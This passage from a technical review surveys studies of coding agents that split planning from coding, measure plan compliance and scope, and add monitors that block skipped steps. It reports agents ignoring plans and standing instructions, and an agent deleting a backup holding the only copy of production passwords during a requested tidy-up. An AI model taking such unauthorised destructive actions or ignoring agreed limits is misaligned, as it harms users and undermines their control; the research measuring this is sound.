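If most of the gain comes from the planner, a developer might use a powerful model to plan and a much smaller one to code, an arrangement Wang and colleagues call Large-Planner-Small-Coder. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, had already passed plans between large and small models to cut costs. The table shows how GPT-5.6-Sol's plans affected four smaller coders, with GPT-5.6-Sol itself in the last row.

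| Coder | LiveCodeBench, no plan | LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.6-Sol's plan | Code2Bench, no plan | Code2Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 50.10 | 24.88 | 34.56 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57 | 56.57 | 30.41 | 39.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.86 | 68.00 | 34.10 | 38.10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29 | 71.05 | 34.56 | 38.40 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | 36.87 | 41.17 |

On LiveCodeBench, both 27-billion-parameter coders did better with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than GPT-5.6-Sol itself did. On Code2Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol was the best coder for its own plans, but Ministral-3-14B scored within 1.4 points of it.

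These results make sense because the hard part of a contest problem is usually finding a method that is correct and fast enough, and the strong planner's plan supplies that method, along with the data structures and the order of operations. The coder mainly has to translate the plan into Python.

The arrangement has limits even on these problems. Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B, working from Qwen3.5-27B's plans, scored 37.71 on LiveCodeBench and beat the much larger Qwen3-32B, which scored 27.43 with no plan. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.86 when it wrote the code directly. Someone already running Qwen3.5-27B would therefore lose about nine points by passing its plans to Qwen3-4B, which makes sense only if the saving is worth the lower score.

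A coder can also be too weak to benefit from a better plan. GPT-5.6-Sol was a better planner than DeepSeek-V4-Pro for every coder except Gemma-3-4B, which scored 26.10 on LiveCodeBench with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans and 28.00 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A strong coder can do worse with a weaker model's plans than with no plan. Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.29 without a plan and 50.86 with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B.

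Wang and colleagues also trained three small coders further on a million ordinary programming examples. The training improved direct coding in five of the six combinations of coder and benchmark. In those five, it raised the score in 19 of 20 tests that used a plan from another model and left the score unchanged in the remaining test. A developer can therefore improve the coder without tailoring it to a particular planner.

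Hadhoud and colleagues tried a similar handoff with three models as coders and several stronger models as planners. Every coder did at least as well with a stronger model's plan as with its own. In some cases, a weaker coder turned a plan into working code more often than the model that wrote the plan.

### How a correct plan can still fail

A coding model can receive a sound plan and still write the wrong program. One LiveCodeBench problem involves the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence of at most k numbers. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed it with no plan. Qwen3-8B then planned to avoid listing every subsequence by sorting the numbers and counting how often each one is the smallest or largest. In the list 1, 2, 3 with k = 2, the number 1 is the smallest element of three subsequences: {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Ministral-3-8B wrote correct code from this plan, but Qwen3-8B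 did not. Neither model wrote a correct program from Ministral-3-8B's own plan, which used a different method.

*Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied such failures in MetaGPT, Self-Collaboration and PairCoder, three systems that assign planning and coding to separate agents. All agents within each system used the same model, so any failure at the handoff came from splitting the work rather than from differences between models.

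The experiment started with problems that a system had already solved. GPT-4o reworded each one by rephrasing a sentence, adding one, expanding one into two or condensing two into one. In a manual check of 500 reworded problems, 99.2% kept their original meaning. A search program kept the rewordings that lowered the success rate or changed the plan, and then reworded those again. A problem counted as failed only if the system got the same wording wrong in all ten attempts.

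Between 7.9% and 83.3% of the previously solved problems failed, depending on the system, the model and the problem set. The lowest figure came from PairCoder with GPT-4o on basic Python exercises. The highest came from MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on contest problems, where the share solved fell from an already low 15.2% to 2.4%.

These percentages describe a worst case, because they count every problem for which a deliberate search found at least one harmful wording. A developer who happens to phrase a request differently should run into trouble much less often. Lyu and colleagues also didn't test the same rewordings on a model working alone. Such a model may be just as sensitive to wording, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting the work made the systems more fragile.

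To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined 150 of the failures by hand. In 113 of them (75.3%), the plan was logically correct but the coder didn't implement it properly. They call this the planner-coder gap. Another 23 failures came from a wrong plan, and 14 came from problems that were ambiguous in the first place. The 113 failures at the handoff fell into five patterns:

| What the coder got wrong | Share | Example |
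|---|---|---|
| A core concept | 32.7% | The task was to delete every number that appears more than once. The plan called for removing "all duplicates", and the coder kept one copy of each. |
| A condition | 22.1% | The plan combined the signs of some numbers with their sum. The coder left out the special treatment of zero. |
| An edge case | 19.5% | The plan mentioned a case but not the expected result, so the coder had to guess. |
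| Multi-step logic | 15.9% | The coder couldn't follow "sort the coordinates of each row by columns". |
| A phrase about quantity or position | 9.7% | The coder misread phrases such as "at least as much as". |

In several of these examples, the plan may be as much at fault as the coder. "Remove all duplicates" is ambiguous, and a coder that keeps one copy of each number has arguably followed it. The code might pass a check for plan compliance, and a person could easily approve the plan without noticing the ambiguity. Giving the coder the original request along with the plan, as Wang and colleagues did, gives it a chance to resolve such ambiguities.

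By contrast, Hadhoud and colleagues found that seven of ten failures began with a wrong plan. An expert contest programmer reviewed 22 plans that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for one contest, and judged 15 correct and 7 wrong. Twelve of the correct plans led to accepted programs, and none of the wrong ones did.

The choice of problems probably explains much of this difference. Lyu and colleagues used only problems that each system had already solved, so the planner could usually find a valid method. Hadhoud and colleagues used every problem in the contest, including ones that were too hard for the planner. Both samples are small, but together they suggest that wrong plans cause more of the failures on hard problems, and misread plans cause more of the failures on easier ones.

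### Adding a monitor between planner and coder

Lyu and colleagues tried two ways to repair the handoff. They wrote two extra wordings of each problem and divided the system's attempts among the three versions. They also added a monitor, another agent running on the same model, between the planner and the coder.

The monitor first expands the plan by defining key terms, explaining phrases about quantity, breaking complicated steps into smaller ones and working through three edge cases. For the duplicates problem, it would have to state whether one copy stays. After the coder finishes, the monitor reads the code without running it, compares it with the expanded plan and can send the code back once for revision.

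The repaired systems solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the problems that had failed. Some of that improvement may come just from changing the wording. The search had picked out a phrasing that a system couldn't handle, so trying two others would help even if the handoff stayed the same. But the monitor also contributed. In tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, removing either the plan expansion or the code check lowered the repair rate, and the code check alone achieved about 40% of the full method's repairs.

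The monitor sometimes corrected the plan as well. For Self-Collaboration with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the method fixed 83.9% of the handoff failures and 57.1% of the failures caused by wrong plans. When the researchers repeated the search for harmful wordings on the repaired systems, they found up to 85.7% fewer failures.

All these systems ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which date from 2024 or earlier. Rewording generally caused fewer new failures in systems with GPT-4o than in those with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the GPT-4o systems also gained less from the repair. Newer models probably misread plans less often, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The five patterns are still useful as a checklist for anyone writing or approving a plan.

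### What short problems leave out

The problems in LiveCodeBench and Code2Bench, like those used to test MapCoder and LPW, involve no existing project, so the planner doesn't have to choose which files to change and the coder can't make out-of-scope edits to existing code. The scores also don't measure plan compliance, because a coder that ignored the plan and passed the tests would count as a success for the plan.

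Requests in real projects also leave more requirements unstated. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 tasks from 31 projects averaging about 273,000 lines of code. Each task had, on average, 4.5 requirements that mattered for the solution but weren't clear from the request. In one task, the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine removed spaces at the edges of values when it imported tab-separated files, even if the user had turned that feature off. The request didn't mention that imports of comma-separated files had to stay as they were. The same importer handles both formats, so a rule limiting which source files the coder could edit couldn't have confined the fix to tab-separated imports.

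Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on these tasks with six models, and the agents solved 31.5% on average. A judging model attributed each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the agent and model, compared with 5.5% to 17.8% for poor planning and 7.4% to 37.4% for faulty coding. This method attributes more failures to the early stages, because a run with both a missed requirement and a coding error counts only as a missed requirement. Still, if a planner misses an unstated limit, enforcing the plan won't add it, and a reviewer who knows the project has the best chance of catching the omission.

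Passing plans between models seems to help on real projects. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested this in *DCAS* on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects. The coder, Qwen3-Coder-30B running inside Claude Code, solved 42.8% of the issues with no plan and 48.2% with its own plan. It solved 54.2% or 56.0% with plans from Claude Opus 4.5, depending on a setting, and 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 15-point gain with Sonnet's plans, 5.4 points came from adding a planning stage and 9.6 from using a better planner. Opus is more capable than Sonnet but was the worse planner here, perhaps because its plans required more ability than the small coder had.

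Unlike on the short problems, a separate planning stage helped even when the same model wrote both the plan and the code. The gain was smaller in two other harnesses, at 1.4 points in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent. Planning probably helped because the planner could explore the project before writing, so its plan contained facts that the coder would otherwise have had to find. The planner had up to 500 turns for this, on top of the coder's 100. The agent with no plan had only 100 turns, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a written plan from the benefit of extra exploration.

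*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (Chong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a plan helps when it brings in new information. The researchers had models improve programs for graphics processors step by step. A separate planning step lowered the success rate when the planner had no feedback on the current program, but raised it when the planner received error reports and speed measurements, especially for weaker models. All the models did worse when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it no longer matched the program.

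Thangarajah and colleagues measured only whether the tests passed. Their coder could have made unnecessary changes to the projects' existing code, but a patch that fixed the bug and also rewrote an unrelated function would have counted as a success, with or without a plan.

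## Experiments on whether agents follow the plan they are given

Measuring plan compliance requires examining trajectories as well as test results. *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of *From Plan to Action*, does this on a large scale. It tests SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agent tried to fix real issues from SWE-bench Verified and a few from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that models are less likely to have seen in training.

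The paper tests each model under eight plan settings. It reports 21,120 trajectories in its conclusion but 16,991 in its abstract. The smaller number is almost exactly one run per combination of model, task and setting, so the larger one probably includes repeat runs.

SWE-agent's standard plan is a four-step routine in the prompt, and it is only advisory.

### Measuring compliance

Software first assigns the agent's actions to the four phases of the plan:

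- Navigation (N): searching for, opening and reading files related to the issue.
- Reproduction (R): writing a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): editing the application's code.
- Validation (V): rerunning the reproduction test, or writing new tests, to check the patch.

In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug, and edited the file. It then wrote and ran a broader test, edited the file again to handle special cases, and reran the test. The sequence of phases is N R P V P V. Returning to an earlier phase doesn't count as a violation, because the measures depend only on when each phase first occurs. Actions that fit none of the four phases, such as running the project's existing tests, count as unplanned phases.

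Liu and colleagues then calculate three scores and combine them:

```
Coverage:  PPC = planned phases that occurred / planned phases
Order:     POC = most planned phases whose first occurrences
                 are in the planned order / planned phases
Fidelity:  PPF = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned phases)
Overall:   PC  = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)
```

The successful run above scores 1 on every metric. In a second run, the agent began with reproduction at step 1, navigated from step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. In plan order (N, R, P, V), the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so three of the four phases are in order and POC is 3/4. All four phases occurred, so PPC is 1. If there were no unplanned phases, PC is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91. This run still failed to fix the issue.

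In a third run, which also failed, the agent navigated, patched and submitted. It covered two of the four phases, so PPC and POC are both 0.5, PPF is 1 and PC is about 0.63.

The formula penalizes a skipped phase twice, because a phase that never occurs can't be in order either. If an otherwise perfect run skips one phase, its PC falls to about 0.83. One phase out of order gives 0.91, and one unplanned phase gives 0.93. The score doesn't measure how well the agent carried out each phase, so a worthless test counts as much as a good one.

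### Behavior under the standard plan

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually went through all the phases in order but added many actions. GPT-5 mini also added actions, and it often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a PPF of 0.99, but it frequently skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest overall compliance.

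Some of these deviations were good practice. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which can reveal whether a patch has broken something else. The standard plan includes only new tests, so running the existing ones lowered their scores. A low PPF can therefore reflect an incomplete plan.

### What happened when the plan changed

The other seven settings removed the plan, removed one phase, added phases, changed the order or repeated the plan during the run. The table shows average PC on SWE-bench Verified for four of these settings, measured against the altered plan. Each cell lists the average for runs that fixed the issue, followed by the average for runs that didn't.

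| Model | No reproduction phase | No validation phase | Patch before reproduction | Plan repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

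#### No plan

All four models solved fewer issues without a plan, when the agent received only the issue and an instruction to change the code to resolve it. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which followed most of the routine without being told to. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated the code and patched it, and their success rates fell much further, especially DeepSeek-R1's.

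Each model also solved some issues that it had failed with the standard plan. Many of these differences were due to chance, because the same model can solve an issue on one attempt and fail it on the next. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and identified the tasks on which each model's result never changed. Restricting the comparison to those tasks removed most of the extra successes:

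| Model | Solved only without the plan | Same, on tasks with stable results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 |

In the remaining cases, the agent failed because it followed the plan. The plan included a step to reproduce the bug, for which the agent wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly changed its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may have memorized some of these fixes from its training data.

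#### One phase removed

Removing the bug reproduction phase from the plan lowered the success rates of all four models. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini sometimes reproduced the bug anyway, but less consistently than when they had no plan. They seem to have skipped reproduction more often because the plan omitted it. If so, an approved plan that lists code changes but no tests could make a coding agent less likely to test.

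Removing validation greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's performance, because the model normally uses validation to find and correct its own bad patches. Devstral-small's performance fell less than it had when reproduction was removed. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan, performed only slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. This is true overall, but not for every combination of model and omitted phase. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell only slightly when the plan omitted validation but substantially when it had no plan.

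We can learn little from DeepSeek-R1's low scores about whether the phases removed from its plan were useful, because changing the plan somehow disrupted the model's ability to use its tools. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs. It wrote the calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't execute, and the harness ended the run after repeated errors. Similar failures occurred when the plan omitted validation or included extra phases.

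#### Phases added

In one setting, the agent was told to run the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did something similar, and their success rates fell only slightly, probably by chance. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell more, and it skipped many of the planned phases. Liu and colleagues think the long test output led it to work on fixing the test setup instead of finding the bug.

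In another setting, the models were asked to summarize their changes before submission. This made almost no difference to three of them, probably because the summary came after the main work. DeepSeek-R1 again produced malformed tool calls, this time in 413 runs.

Adding a sensible step to a plan can therefore be harmful if the step comes early and the model doesn't normally take it, so the advice to make plans more complete doesn't always hold.

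#### Phases reordered

When the plan was reordered to put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. In successful runs, it did nearly everything in the plan (PPC 0.99), but its POC was 0.75, the score for having one of four phases out of order. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini both solved somewhat fewer issues with the reordered plan.

DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new plan and went directly from navigation to patching. The new order made no real difference. The model solved 196 issues, up from 191 with the standard plan, but on tasks with stable results its success rate fell from 38.3% to 38%.

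#### Plan repeated

Inserting the standard plan into the context every five steps raised the success rate of all four models but improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Compliance stayed about the same for the other three. Liu and colleagues report that the reminders kept agents from starting side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders.

Reminders are easy to add and were the only change that helped every model. The repeated runs make this result more credible, but they don't rule out chance, because a task with stable results under the standard plan could still have varying results under another plan.

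### Whether compliance leads to success

Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) followed the standard plan more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 did too, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely in failed runs, although this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.285).

GPT-5 mini's behavior suggests an explanation. It often skipped reproducing the fault on easy issues, where the description already made the fault clear, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. So even if following the plan helped, the model would still have followed it most closely on the issues it was most likely to fail.

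DeepSeek-R1 may show the opposite distortion. A run that ends early because of broken tool calls covers few phases and also fails, so compliance and success fall together whether or not the plan is good. With the repeated plan, its failed runs covered an average of 28% of the phases, or slightly more than one of the four. For the other three models, the compliance scores of successful and failed runs in the table above never differ by more than 0.05, so a run's score would be little help in predicting whether it succeeded.

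The changes to the plan are better evidence, because Liu and colleagues controlled them. Every model succeeded less often when the plan was removed and more often when it was repeated. But a plan can evidently help a model that doesn't follow it closely. The DeepSeek models followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small did, yet their success rates fell more when it was removed. Repeating the plan also helped three models whose compliance barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan keeps a model's step-by-step reasoning focused on the goal even when the model doesn't follow the plan properly.

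### Why agents depart from the plan

Of the several explanations Liu and colleagues offer, the best supported is that models learn a way of working during training and fall back on it. Without a plan, Devstral-small followed most of the standard routine, and it kept its usual order when a plan changed that order. DeepSeek-V3 mostly navigated and patched without a plan, and it tended to drop the other phases even when the plan included them. The researchers didn't examine or alter the models' training, so they infer these habits from behavior alone.

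A second explanation is that the plan loses influence as the context fills with code, error messages and earlier reasoning. The success of reminders fits this explanation, but across all runs, compliance was very slightly higher in longer ones. Devstral-small had the longest runs, with an average of 86 distinct actions, and covered the planned phases most reliably. DeepSeek-V3 averaged only 15, yet it was the only model whose compliance improved with reminders. Reminders may work mainly because they repeat the instruction just before the next decision, which could help in short runs too.

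The third explanation is contamination, in which the models saw SWE-bench Verified issues or their solutions in training. A model might then follow the routine because it had learned the routine along with the answers. To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, where compliance fell by an average of 13%. The DeepSeek models often spent the whole run navigating and patching without reaching validation.

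That drop is consistent with contamination, but SWE-bench Pro is also harder, and an agent that can't find a working patch has less reason to validate one. The sample was also small. The models solved so few of the 266 Python tasks that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This selection favors the standard plan in any comparison of success rates, because it had already worked at least once on every task.

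### Plans written for a particular task

An approved plan is much more specific than SWE-agent's general routine. A more direct test would check whether the finished code carries out each item in the plan, as Felder and colleagues do. The four models also date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than today's leading ones.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap with newer models that wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out themselves. The plan was only advisory. A rule-based checker matched the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the checker could score occurred in the right order, though the agent could do other things in between.

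On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its own plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. Longer plans were generally followed less often. Qwen3.6-35B followed 22.3% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 13.6% of those with six or seven.

A run counts as a failure if the agent misses a single step, so these numbers look worse than the agent's record on individual steps. The plans averaged about five steps. If each step had the same independent chance of being followed, a rate of roughly 70% to 75% per step would produce these results. Longer plans would then fail more often even if the agent followed each step at the same rate.

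The checker is also imprecise. Oota and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on 100 runs in a simulated household. Agreement was low, at 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators agreed with each other about as little, at 0.35. Judging whether an action fulfills a planned step is evidently hard even for people, and vague steps would make any compliance check unreliable.

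The experiment also compared advisory plans with plans that software carried out. In the version closest to an approved plan, the model wrote a complete plan and the software worked through it without allowing revisions. In the hierarchical version, which was the most successful on these coding tasks, a coordinating model divided the job into smaller goals and gave them to workers. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each arrangement solved.

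| Model | No plan | Advisory plan | Fixed plan run by software | Hierarchical plan run by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |

An advisory plan helped only Qwen3.6-35B. Having software run a fixed plan nearly doubled Gemma-4-26B's success rate and also helped Qwen3.6-35B considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the strongest of the three, did slightly worse with the fixed plan than with no plan, so weaker models may benefit more from an enforced plan.

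The gains don't necessarily come from better compliance. Software that hands out the work in pieces also gives the model a simpler job at each point, which could help even with a mediocre plan. The software enforced only the order of steps and didn't limit which files the agent could change.

### Stopping an agent that skips a step

If skipping steps causes failures, preventing skips should raise the success rate. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LivePlan, a system that watches SWE-agent as it works. Before each action, LivePlan uses fixed rules to check whether the agent is about to patch before it has located the fault, finish without a patch, or submit without validating. If so, it blocks the action and advises the agent. After five blocks in a row, it allows the action so that the run doesn't stall. LivePlan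 also responds when the agent repeats itself or spends too long in one phase.

The advice can be a preset message or a suggestion from a stronger model that has read the issue and the recent steps. The table shows the results on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

| Model doing the work | Runs with an attempt to skip a phase | Solved without LivePlan | Solved with preset messages | Solved with the stronger model's advice |
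|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 21.76% | 25.00% | 34.09% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 43.9% | 13.17% | 18.94% | 28.41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.9% | 52.50% | 54.17% | 57.95% |

The full system raised success by 5 to 15 percentage points, but preset messages alone added only 2 to 6. More than half of each gain therefore came from a stronger model suggesting what to do next. The plan can't explain all of the smaller gains either, because the rules also dealt with repetition and delay. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, improved even though it almost never tried to skip a phase.

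Compliance also depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V3 tried to skip a phase in 28.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 80.7% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, while MiniMax-M2.5's rate fell from 6.2% to 1.9%. Harder and less familiar tasks therefore don't always make an agent abandon its routine, and some of the low compliance in the earlier study may be due to its weak models.

The experiment also included SAGE, a system in which a stronger model analyzes a finished run and writes a more detailed plan for a second attempt. With the same models, SAGE raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's success rate by 5 points but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 3 and MiniMax-M2.5's by 2. Its plans could name exact lines and supply code, but these details were often wrong. In one case, the plan called for adding a class to a file that didn't exist. Gemini-2.5-Flash spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished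 without a patch, although it had solved the same issue without SAGE.

Liu and colleagues found that the weaker models often couldn't recognize when instructions were wrong and followed them faithfully. A detailed plan makes it easier to check whether the agent complied, but it also contains more claims that can be wrong.

### Stronger models and everyday use

There is less evidence on today's strongest models. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 3D browser games from an empty folder, using models that included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3. A lead agent wrote a blueprint covering the game's mechanics, code structure, controls and artwork, and an execution agent then built the game. Typical runs took several hours and roughly 700 to 1,100 tool calls.

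In the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal, which suggests that long runs are less of a problem for these models. But an agent can remember the goal without following the blueprint. Agents could also stay on task for hours without building everything they were supposed to. The best configuration scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game did what its specification required.

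*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined the standing instructions that ordinary software projects keep in files such as AGENTS.md. The researchers collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 code changes that agents had made in 268 projects. A model wrote small programs to check individual instructions, and the researchers kept a program only if it passed enough test cases and agreed with at least one other program the model had written independently.

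Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. The pattern differed between agents and between types of instruction. If plans work the same way, an agent could have a good overall compliance rate and still always ignore the limit that matters most to the developer. Voria and colleagues suggest rewriting the instructions that agents ignore or enforcing them by other means. Their method relies on finished changes, so it can't detect a skipped step that left no trace in the code.

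Users also complain about agents that abandon a plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts user reports of failed delegation into categories. In 763 reports (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course of work, for instance from a plan it had agreed with the user. Another 863 (13.0%) involved violations of explicit instructions. Only 35 (0.5%) described an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These shares suggest that users run into agents that stray from a plan far more often than agents that follow one too rigidly, but they don't measure how often agents deviate, because people are more likely to post about failures they notice.

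## Experiments on edits outside the agreed scope

User complaints show that coding agents stray from agreed work, but not how often. To measure the frequency, researchers have to decide in advance which changes a task calls for and then compare them with the changes the agent made. Few such experiments include an approved plan, but several test one important part of a plan, a written statement of what the agent may change.

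### Precision, recall and F1

The usual scores compare two sets of files:

```
E = files that the task calls for changing (expected files)
C = files that the agent changed

Precision = number of files in both E and C / number in C
Recall    = number of files in both E and C / number in E
F1        = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)
```

Precision falls when the agent edits files it should have left alone, and recall falls when it misses files it should have edited. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high.

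In the to-do example, the plan listed model.py, api.py and test_api.py, and the coder changed model.py, api.py and utils.py. Two of the three changed files were in the plan, so precision is 2/3. The coder changed two of the three planned files, so recall is also 2/3, and so is F1.

These scores penalize the coder for editing utils.py, even though the app needs the two-line fix there. A coder that left the file alone would score higher, with a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, but its app would crash. A required edit to a helper therefore shouldn't count as a violation. If we add utils.py to the expected files, the original coder's precision rises to 1, its recall to 3/4 and its F1 to 0.86. But then rewriting the name function, which is in the same file, doesn't lower the score.

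It is better to classify each change separately. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, count an edit as extra if it falls outside the functions the agent had to write and those functions didn't mechanically require it. New imports don't count, and neither do helpers that the requested code calls. By this rule, the rewritten name function is an extra edit, but the fix to the date helper is not. But a person or a model has to judge each change, whereas a short program can compare two lists of files.

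### The Boundary Contracts pilot

Eun and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether the two-stage design reduces out-of-scope edits. They took 40 maintenance tasks from one company's internal system, which has more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The tasks were of eight kinds, such as adding a field to a response, changing a validation rule or correcting a calculation, with five tasks of each kind.

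The same Codex-based agent attempted every task twice, once with only the request and once with a "Boundary Contract" as well. This contract was a list that gave files the four roles described earlier (editable, inspect-only, required and protected). A separate agent wrote it before coding began, using a knowledge base, prepared in advance, of which files usually change together and which rules apply to each kind of change. The list contained no code and didn't describe the solution. It could offer several candidate sets of files, and the coding agent chose the one that fit the request best.

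The researchers scored each patch against a separate record of the files the task should change, the files it should leave alone, and the behavior and tests it required. A model drafted each review, and a person checked and corrected it. A patch was "strictly acceptable" only if it had all the required behavior and tests, no blocking defect and no sign that it might break something else.

| Measure, over 40 tasks | Request only | Request and file roles |
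|---|---|---|
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Omitted expected edits | 62 | 34 |
| Average F1 per task | 0.440 | 0.682 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with all required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

The list helped the agent choose the right files to edit, rather than simply making it more cautious. Eun and colleagues also report F1 scores pooled over all tasks, 0.438 without the list and 0.726 with it. Together with the counts in the table, these scores imply that the agent edited about 100 files in each condition, of which about 46 were expected files without the list and about 74 with it.

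#### Finding files or staying within limits

The list may have helped only by pointing the agent to the right part of a large system. If so, a good search tool could do the same job, and the file roles would add nothing. To check this, Eun and colleagues separately analyzed the 21 tasks in which the agent edited at least one of the same files in both runs. On these tasks, the agent had either found at least part of the right area without help or gone to the same wrong area in both runs.

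The table shows the results without and with the list. The figures for the other 19 tasks are the totals minus the figures for the 21 tasks.

| Measure | 21 tasks with a common file | Other 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits | 29 → 9 | 27 → 13 |
| Blocking defects | 19 → 11 | 33 → 15 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 7 → 11 | 2 → 7 |

Extra edits fell by 69% on the tasks with a common file and by 52% on the others, so better searching probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Better searching may explain much of the improvement in working code, though. The share of required behavior that the patches delivered rose from 0.429 to 0.673 across all 40 tasks, but only from 0.673 to 0.750 on the 21 tasks with a common file.

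This comparison can't fully separate the two explanations, because an agent that found one correct file may still have needed the list to find the others. Eun and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which both runs receive the same files to read but only one receives the roles. They also haven't tested the four roles separately, so it's unclear whether the agent benefited more from being told which files to edit or which to leave alone.

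#### How far the pilot applies to approved plans

The list was advisory, and the agent still made 22 extra edits when it had the list. Blocking those edits might have improved the results further, or it might have stopped correct work, as write blocking did in the Claim Plane test. Some runs with the list failed because the boundary was too narrow or left out a file that the task needed. Others failed because the agent wrote the wrong code in the right files.

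Nobody approved the lists, so the pilot doesn't measure what a human reviewer adds. The agent that wrote them also had a knowledge base built for this system, which many planners lack. A planner that has to work out the files without one could easily produce worse lists.

The agent ran each task only once per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The reviewers judged the patches by reading them and didn't run the project's test suite, so a patch they rated strictly acceptable might still fail it. Only one person checked the reviews. Several kinds of error fell by half, which is a large enough drop to take seriously, but the result comes from one project and one agent.

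### Stating the limits in the request

Scope also covers actions other than editing code. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary request doesn't list everything that is off limits. They call an action overeager if the request didn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads a sensitive file. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have passed.

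In a pilot, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user had authorized. The table shows how often Claude Code acted outside the scope with each of three models.

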